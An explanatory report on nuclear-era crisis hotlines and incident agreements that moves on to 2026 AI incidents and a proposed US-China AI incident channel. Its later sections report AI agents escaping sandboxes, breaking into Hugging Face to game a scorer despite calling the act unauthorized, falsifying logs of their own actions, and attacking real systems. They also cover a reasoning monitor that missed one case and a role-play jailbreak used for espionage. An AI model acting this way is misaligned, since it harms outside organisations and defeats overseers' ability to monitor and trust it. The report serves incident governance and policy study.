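The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (FAS, 1963), on 20 June 1963. It required each government to keep its end of the link working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. It did not require either government to send a message in any particular situation, or to answer one. The link used teleprinters, not telephones, and Moscow wrote in Russian while Washington wrote in English. Kennedy (1963) presented it as a first step towards making war "by accident or miscalculation" less likely.

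The first duty to report an accident came eight years later, in the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, signed in September 1971. Each side had to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and try to make the weapon harmless. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems and signs of interference with those systems, and give advance notice of any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory towards the other country. The two sides would mainly use the hotline for urgent messages.

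The 1971 agreement came out of the arms talks at which Gerard Smith and Nikolai Ogarkov had clashed over launch on warning, not out of any single scare. It was a serious attempt to deal with false alarms, but it left a large gap. A government had to report strange objects or interference only if they could "create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", and each government judged that for itself. The agreement's literal wording did not cover errors inside a country's own computers, which caused the worst American alarms. Brezhnev learned of the November 1979 alarm from the press.

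The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 followed a series of frightening encounters in the late 1960s, when American and Soviet ships bumped each other and aircraft flew mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making repeated close passes of an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. According to FAS, the two navies promised to keep their ships clear of each other's formations, stop simulating attacks, and avoid dropping objects near the other side's ships or shining lights at their bridges. They also promised to give notice of dangerous activities at sea, normally three to five days ahead, to report incidents through naval attachés, and to meet every year to review the agreement.

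John Warner, who signed that agreement as secretary of the navy, later became a senator and worked with his colleague Sam Nunn to press for permanent offices to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The centres exchanged the notices that arms control treaties required, over a fax link separate from the hotline. According to the commentary in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the centres were not meant to manage crises.

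Much of their traffic came from a further agreement in May 1988. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* required at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. For launches from submarines, a government was allowed to give the launch area as just a sea or a quarter of an ocean, to avoid revealing the submarine's position.

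The 1988 rules closed a gap in the earlier notification requirements. In March 1980, Soviet training launches near the Kuril Islands led the United States to convene a threat assessment conference. The 1971 agreement probably did not require notice of those launches, because the missiles landed in Soviet territory. Under the 1988 rules, American officers would have known a day ahead that Soviet submarines planned to fire missiles, and roughly where the missiles would land.

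None of these agreements required either government to take a missile off alert, allow more time for a decision or give up the option of launching on warning. The United States wrote that option into its war plan eight years after it signed the accidents agreement.

### The centre that never opened

In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to a more ambitious plan, under which American and Russian officers would sit together in Moscow and share data from their countries' satellites and radars, almost immediately if possible. The preamble to the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, gave as a reason the need to prevent a launch caused by "false warning".

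For each ballistic missile launch, the centre would report the time, the general type of missile, its direction and the expected place and time of impact. It would also report other countries' missile launches if they might confuse either side. The officers would not tell each other which sensor had supplied the data.

The centre could have helped most with a real launch that looked threatening, because American data might have shown Russian officers that a rocket was heading somewhere harmless. It would have been less useful during an alarm like Stanislav Petrov's, when nothing had been launched. American officers could have reported that they saw nothing, but the United States would presumably have sent the same report if it were attacking.

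The two countries had already run a temporary joint centre over the New Year of 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date, and FAS describes it as a success. The permanent centre never opened because of legal details. The agreement barred construction until the two governments had settled who would pay for any damage, and it left taxes and customs duties for later. A Fox News (2015) report, which dates from the first year of George W. Bush's presidency despite the later date on the page, blamed the delay on these problems and on the change of president. The legal problems were still blocking the project when lawyers met in Moscow in June 2008, according to a leaked cable, the U.S. Department of State's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). By then the agreement had only two years of its ten-year term left.

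Neither government seems to have opposed the centre, and both presidents had signed a document linking it to the prevention of nuclear war. But nobody with the authority to settle a dispute over tax and liability cared enough to do so.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula. It was much larger than any earlier rocket launched from Andøya, and the radar apparently raised an alarm.

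Norway had given notice of the launch and of the areas where ships should watch for falling debris. Podvig thinks the alarm most likely happened because this notice never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the early-warning command centre either. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards. The American and Soviet agreements on launches did not bind Norway and dealt with the two countries' own missiles.

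The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that connects the Russian president with the military leadership, to discuss the rocket. Many accounts rely on this claim, but it is probably untrue. Podvig found that no knowledgeable, disinterested source had confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, gave him some evidence that officials had demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Russian reporting was also unreliable. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot down the rocket, although Russia had no such defences in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

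Barrett and colleagues estimated a one-in-three chance that a leader who considered launching over a false alarm would do so. That estimate rests on a single case, Yeltsin's use of the briefcase. If he did not use it, their method has no evidence and returns its starting value of one in two. The estimated chance of an alarm reaching that stage would also fall, partly offsetting the increase, but the calculation still depends heavily on one politician's story.

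The alarm was real, and it is a useful test of a notification system. Norway gave notice as it was supposed to, but a notice has to pass from the launch site through a foreign ministry and a defence ministry to the officer watching the screen, and it can get lost at any of those steps.

### The missile that India fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan during what it described as routine maintenance. The missile carried no warhead and nobody died. Pakistan's military announced the incident the next day, and India publicly admitted its mistake the day after that.

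India and Pakistan had hotlines for this kind of event. Miller lists one between their directors of military operations and another, agreed in 2004, between their foreign ministries. He notes that observers had called the foreign ministry line moribund. India reportedly did not use the hotline to tell Pakistan what had happened. According to some reports, Pakistan prepared to strike back before deciding that something had gone wrong. Pakistan later asked publicly why India had not informed it at once.

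The flight lasted only minutes, so even a prompt call might have come after the missile landed. The call would still have mattered, because Pakistan had to decide how to respond and only India knew that the launch was an accident. Like Petrov, the officers in Pakistan had reason to doubt that they were seeing a real attack, which would hardly have consisted of one missile without a warhead. Several missiles, or one that killed people, would have been much harder to dismiss during two days of official silence from India.

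The problem was human rather than technical. Someone in India had to admit an embarrassing error to a rival within minutes, probably before knowing how it had happened, and any official would have strong reasons to wait. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow at least required such an admission.

### Why calls to Beijing go unanswered

The United States and China have been creating crisis channels since 1998, when they agreed on a telephone link between their presidents. They added a line between their defence ministries in 2008, with video from 2015, and a line for cybercrime in 2016. In November 2025, after meeting China's defence minister, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the two countries would set up more. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) calls such announcements a ritual and reviews what happened when Americans tried to get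 in touch.

| Year | Event | American attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton calls Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | Radio messages to the ship | The ship acknowledges them, then ignores them |
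| 2020 | China fears a US attack before the American election | General Mark Milley uses the defence line | Milley reassures his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary try to reach their counterparts | They cannot reach them |
| 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary uses the defence line | China refuses the call |

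Not all of these failures were failures of a hotline. In 2001 the ambassador was using ordinary diplomatic channels, and in 2016 nobody seems to have tried the defence line. A call on that line also reportedly requires 48 hours' notice, which may suit a conversation between ministers but would rule out using it during a false alarm.

The title of Freeman and McFarland's article comes from a Chinese objection to hotlines and codes of conduct. In Beijing's view, a hotline is like a seat belt for someone who drives too fast. The United States sends ships and aircraft close to China, and a reliable way to defuse accidents would let it do so with less fear of the consequences. A code of conduct for these encounters would also imply that the American patrols were legitimate. Chinese officials would prefer to discuss why the patrols take place.

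Freeman and McFarland give other reasons. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and an early reassurance would give up some of that. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the Soviet Union could risk being open with the Americans because the two were militarily balanced, while China is still weaker. Junior officials who talk to foreigners also risk being accused of falling under foreign influence, so nobody wants to speak until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days.

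The researcher Tong Zhao described how this works in an interview with Mishra for the Institute for Security and Technology (Mishra 2024, *China*). A message on the defence line reportedly goes first to a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, and that office decides which military body should receive it. Zhao also mentioned a channel that avoids these delays. When two satellites are about to collide, the American space operations centre can warn its Chinese counterpart without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. The warning is technical and urgent, and accepting it does not require China to concede anything.

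The seat-belt argument is a reasonable worry about incentives, but it does not explain the 2020 call. China answered because it thought an American attack might be coming and wanted to find out. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, it refused to talk as a way of expressing a grievance. If this pattern holds, Beijing might well answer during a frightening false alarm, when it would need information just as urgently. But one successful call is very little to rely on, and people outside government helped make it possible by telling the Pentagon what China was worried about.

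Some Americans have been just as wary of agreements with China. Pedrozo, a former navy lawyer who had helped negotiate with Beijing, argued in 2012 against copying the Incidents at Sea agreement. He thought a similar agreement with China would raise the Chinese navy's standing by treating it as an equal. He also pointed out that the two countries disagreed about whether foreign militaries could operate off China's coast, and that much of the harassment came from fishing boats and civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. The two countries' 1998 maritime agreement borrowed from the Soviet one, including the annual meetings. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute, it left out the system of signals that the American and Soviet navies had worked out in the first year of their agreement.

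### Have hotlines prevented a war?

Nobody has shown that a hotline has prevented a war, and doing so would be hard. Governments have released few details of when they used the lines, and we can't rerun a crisis without the hotline. Governments that install a hotline may also be the ones that already want to avoid fighting each other. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, called the Moscow link "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, but the administration was proposing to upgrade it that year.

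The best evidence on whether the hotline works comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, because the messages have since become public. Washington and Moscow supported opposite sides and exchanged twenty messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire. FAS credits the hotline with preventing a possible misunderstanding about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Miller gives a less comforting account, in which the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the link on 10 June to warn President Johnson of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased at least partly because Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop fighting. The hotline probably helped both leaders understand how serious the situation was, but leaders can also use it to make threats, as Kosygin did.

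Leaders have also used the hotline to apply pressure at other times. Henry Kissinger wrote that he had sent a message to Moscow during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". Jimmy Carter said he had sent his toughest message as president over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The hotline's designers didn't intend it for threats, though a clear threat can be useful if it stops an opponent from going too far.

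A fast link can also lead leaders to overlook better information. The historians Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, whom Miller cites, found that in 1967 leaders did not take account of an important meeting between diplomats because hotline messages were moving faster than ordinary diplomacy.

The hotline seems to have made little difference during false alarms in the warning systems. Officers resolved the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 using their own sensors, and no leader is known to have used the link to check an alarm in progress. This is partly because satellites allowed only about 20 minutes before a launch decision. In that time, a leader would have to hear of the alarm and compose a message, and the other side would have to translate it, find its own leader and write back. A denial also would not prove much, because a government that had launched a first strike would have every reason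 to deny it.

Hotlines are better suited to a crisis that lasts for days, when leaders can explain troop movements or ask about them before anyone sees an alarm. They might matter even more after a war had started. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to promote the idea, thought that two countries could limit or end a nuclear war only if they could still communicate. But in 1991 the Australian scholar Desmond Ball concluded that the Moscow link was not built to survive such a war. Both ends were in capitals, which would be among the first targets. Miller still considers the hotline good insurance, which seems right because it costs very little, but it has never been tested in a nuclear war.

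### Lines in daily use

The evidence is better for the Incidents at Sea agreement. Within two years of its signing, incidents between the two navies fell from about 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war drew nearly 150 American and Soviet warships into the eastern Mediterranean, but there were no serious incidents between them. Part of the improvement may have come from better relations, because the early 1970s were the high point of détente. But John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, reported in 1985 that incidents were still far below the level of the 1960s, and by then relations had been bad for years.

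*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) shows how the agreement survived that period. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly harassed the USS *Harlan County* while it watched an exercise in the Barents Sea. The navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to complain about violations, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish hospitality. This hurt their hosts, who repeatedly said that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

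The reviews also changed how the navies behaved. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". After the Soviets complained, the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. According to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), the two navies were still holding the meetings in July 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea.

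This record is better than that of the emergency lines, mostly because of what each side has to do. A naval officer who attends a yearly meeting already knows the person across the table, has a list of specific events to discuss, and can settle most of them without asking a president. Attending is routine, so it does not signal weakness or forgiveness. A call on an emergency line is unusual, so answering it may look like a concession and refusing it is a signal, as China's leaders have understood. The Americans who proposed the Moscow hotline in 1962 wanted to keep it for emergencies so that nobody would mistake a message on it for ordinary business. That restriction makes each message more urgent, but it also gives leaders little practice in using the line.

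Routine channels do more to prevent small incidents than to manage large ones, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had no crisis role. Rules can also become outdated as the forces they cover change. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, found evidence that incidents at sea were increasing again. They were unsure how well the existing agreements would work, partly because the agreements don't cover armed coastguards or cyberattacks.

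Leaders can still cut a line that is used every day. North and South Korea use theirs for many kinds of ordinary business, but it has repeatedly gone out of service in periods of tension. Beijing suspended its line to Taiwan in 2016, after Taiwanese voters elected a president it disliked. The naval reviews were harder to cut because both navies got something they wanted from them, and because an official could give a legal reason for continuing them.

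Freeman and McFarland suggest that Washington should stop expecting Beijing to answer the telephone and should instead look for contacts less likely to become targets in a dispute, such as quiet regular talks and meetings of retired officers. They also support a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text line on which a duty officer could confirm receipt of a message without replying to it. A junior Chinese official could do that without speaking for the leadership, and the Americans would know that their explanation had arrived. The same feature might suit the channel that governments are setting up for AI incidents. Confirming receipt would not have helped in March 2022, because India reportedly sent Pakistan no message.

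## What AI incidents have occurred, and what are the new crisis channels prepared for?

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a crisis channel for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Two months earlier, AI systems under test at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had broken into another company's computers. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of what messages the channel would have to carry, and how soon after an incident anyone would know enough to send one.

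### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which can act on a computer by themselves, for example by running programs. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer that was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents. The testers had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

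The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had improvised a message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

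Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the agents could have passed without breaking into anything. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that earlier training had reinforced this kind of cheating. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead anyway.

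OpenAI's technical report lists several missed chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. Staff found that an intruder had taken over the service. They repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers in charge of the response did not yet understand what the message board meant, and the agents built a new one the next day.

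Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own. On 16 July it announced an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's own network led staff back to the test. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

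Loss of control means that people cannot direct or stop an AI system that is acting against their intentions. This incident was a partial case. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack for more than a week before the alert, but the company could stop the agents and did so soon afterwards. By 25 July it had shut down all training and use of the model mainly responsible. METR also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records it evaluated contained successful falsifications. These were all small, but better falsification would make the next such incident harder to notice.

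METR's account has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, although METR could indicate where it thought something important was missing. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable" to read it. They also admitted to weighing whether their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

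OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while attempting exercises that were supposed to be fictional. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises had left the internet connection open.

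Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. At first it could reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

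Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since Claude had apparently believed the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of this, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

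In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library used by programmers, and fifteen real systems installed it. Researchers later reran the model from points in the middle of the episode, adding evidence that the environment was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also tested a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage or recklessness. The program missed this case because, after reading the model's reasoning, it made the same mistake of treating everything as simulated. NORAD's officers made the opposite error in 1979, when they took a simulation for an attack.

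Anthropic acknowledges that better isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation is not the whole problem. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

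### A false tip and an Australian database

Other incidents did less damage but reached government systems. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that the model filled in a form there suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. A model also submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

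Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The false tip had ended up in spam and nobody was hurt, but a company that took this long to tell police in its own country would be unlikely to tell a foreign ministry any sooner.

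One incident did cross a border. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in training entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Australia is a close American ally. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials there might well have assumed the intrusion was American espionage.

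### Deliberate misuse

The harm in all these cases was unintended, but people also misuse AI systems on purpose. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign whose attackers had used Claude to help break into organisations. They had deceived the model with extended role-playing, and investigators believed they were connected to China, according to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*.

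Insiders can also misuse AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors, hired to help train Anthropic's models, exploited a flaw to get access outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological questions. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nothing in the account suggests the contractors wanted to build a weapon.

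Governments also accuse each other's companies of stealing AI technology. On 8 September three US agencies said that six Chinese firms, probably with Beijing's knowledge, had run "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their answers. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called this groundless.

This sample is skewed towards accidents, because companies that test their own models keep searchable records, while careful thieves and spies leave as little trace as possible. The accidents above also come from American companies and British testers, probably mainly because those groups are more likely to publish them.

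| Incident | Began | What led the company to it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 July | Its own security alert | 9 days |
| Three Claude incidents | April, at the earliest | OpenAI's announcement | About 3 months |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | Collecting records for METR | About 7 months |
| False police tip | 18 July | Not stated | 81 days until the police knew |
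| Contractors' access | Early 2026 | An outside tip | Several weeks |

Where the dates are known, the companies took far longer to notice an incident than to report it. OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection, and Anthropic wrote to the first victims three days after finding the break-ins. Members of Congress still complained, in a letter to Anthropic released by the Office of Rep. Casar, that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that the company would not give them the information they had requested.

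### How the US-China channel came about

The United States and China started with nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 should remain under human control. Their statement set out a shared principle about one use of AI, but it did not give either government a contact to call in a crisis.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, predicted talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the governments did not formalise the dialogue then, and four months passed before they agreed on anything more definite.

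On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Five days after the meeting, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced the agreement.

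Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them together.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
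| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text does not use it. The American wording is probably harmless, but researchers normally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, so an official in either capital could use it as an excuse for not reporting an accident with an ordinary model.

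More importantly, neither text makes clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what a notification would contain, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American proposal of 20 September had specified threats to national security. The published agreement dropped that phrase, so the channel might cover much more than Bessent first suggested, or the two sides may not have agreed on a limit.

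The two governments also want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). A narrow arrangement for exchanging warnings can work despite this disagreement, because neither government has to accept the other's view of global rules to send a message.

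### What was settled by November

Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would also compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not list those topics.

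By 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue, and the channel, from the public evidence, appeared to be only an agreement in principle. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent had promised swift notification but set no time limit. These statements predate the summit, so they don't show whether officials held the dialogue or filled any of these gaps there.

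The arrangement is also unusual in being handled by economic and trade officials. The treasury secretary negotiated it for the United States, and China's commerce ministry expects to continue the work through the trade consultations. Regular trade meetings may help keep the line in use. But tariff disputes are frequent, and a government that walks out of trade talks might abandon the AI channel too. Trade officials would also need technical staff to help them judge whether a report about a misbehaving model was alarming.

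Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, nevertheless told Lim and Kok that the channel would be a step forward because the two sides need only recognise shared vulnerabilities, without trusting each other first. He wanted named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, was more doubtful that the governments would use the channel well. Lim and Kok also point out that private companies are missing. This is a serious omission because in every case above in which a model misbehaved, the developer or its testers held the records that could explain what had happened.

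### The proposed designs

Researchers began working out these details before governments did. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (June 2024) proposed a hotline for both civilian and military AI, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing hotlines. He modelled the proposal on the Soviet-American agreements of 1963 and 1971, and suggested it could include advance notice of very large training runs or newly deployed military systems.

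In his first example, an American drone in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm, and the US military wants China to know that the drone's behaviour is unintended. In his second, China learns that an advanced system in a third country has begun accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to act together. The first resembles India's accidental missile launch of 2022. The second is much harder because the two governments would need to stop or contain a system that neither controls, which a telephone line would not enable them to do.

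After the May summit, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, produced a narrower and more detailed plan. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, recommends a voluntary channel limited to technical facts. It defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model's gradual decline in performance.

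Civilian agencies would run the channel, because a political dispute is especially likely to cut off military contacts. The State Department could lead for the United States, since it already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with AI developers, would provide technical expertise. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator, or the regulator could lead so that messages reach experts immediately.

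Three tiers would govern when and how the two sides used the channel, drawing on a distinction the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep the line in working order. Few of the known incidents of 2026 would have met Elmgren and Koh's definition of an emergency. The false police tip clearly would not have, and the Hugging Face break-in is debatable. Most of the channel's traffic would therefore be routine, and the Incidents at Sea meetings showed that routine contact is an advantage.

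Godek and Elmgren's companion proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would create a standing forum around the channel, modelled on the two countries' 1998 maritime agreement. Its members would agree on definitions, exchange information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Industry representatives would take part, which would address the gap that Lim and Kok identified. The proposal would leave physical accidents involving military AI to existing defence channels, including the defence telephone line. That line may be too slow to help in a case like Ruhl's drone.

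### The problem of not knowing whose attack it is

Elmgren and Koh would keep clearly adversarial incidents that investigators have attributed to a state out of the channel, along with any discussion of who was to blame. This is sensible because a government is unlikely to confess to espionage on a telephone line, and accusations would soon turn a technical channel into another place to argue. Their rule would exclude the 2025 espionage campaign.

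But people often don't know at first whether a state is responsible. Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company. On 16 July 2026 it would have known only that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and Beijing might have used the channel to ask whether the agent was American. US officials would presumably have asked the leading AI companies. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it thought it might be a victim, and it did not know about its agents' role until 20 July. Washington would probably have sent an honest denial, which would have proved false within days and might then have looked like a lie.

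The channel could reduce this danger if its rules let either side report what it had observed without accusing anyone, and let the other side reply that it was still checking. Early answers should be explicitly provisional. This approach fits Elmgren and Koh's emphasis on technical facts. Their exclusion should probably apply only after attribution, so that officials could use the channel while they were still investigating.

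### Duties to report at home

A government can pass on only what it knows about AI incidents, and most of that information will come from companies. Some laws now require companies to report these incidents.

The European Union's AI Act applies such a duty to developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, gives companies that sign it two days to make a first report of a disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

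California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term "critical safety incident" covers catastrophic harm, death or injury caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over one, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

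Neither law clearly covers the Hugging Face break-in. The model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European rules may not apply to it. The case for reporting is stronger for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was commercially available. California's law covers models that a company uses only internally, but nobody was injured, so the duty to report would depend on whether the agents' falsified records counted as deceiving OpenAI, which a lawyer could argue either way.

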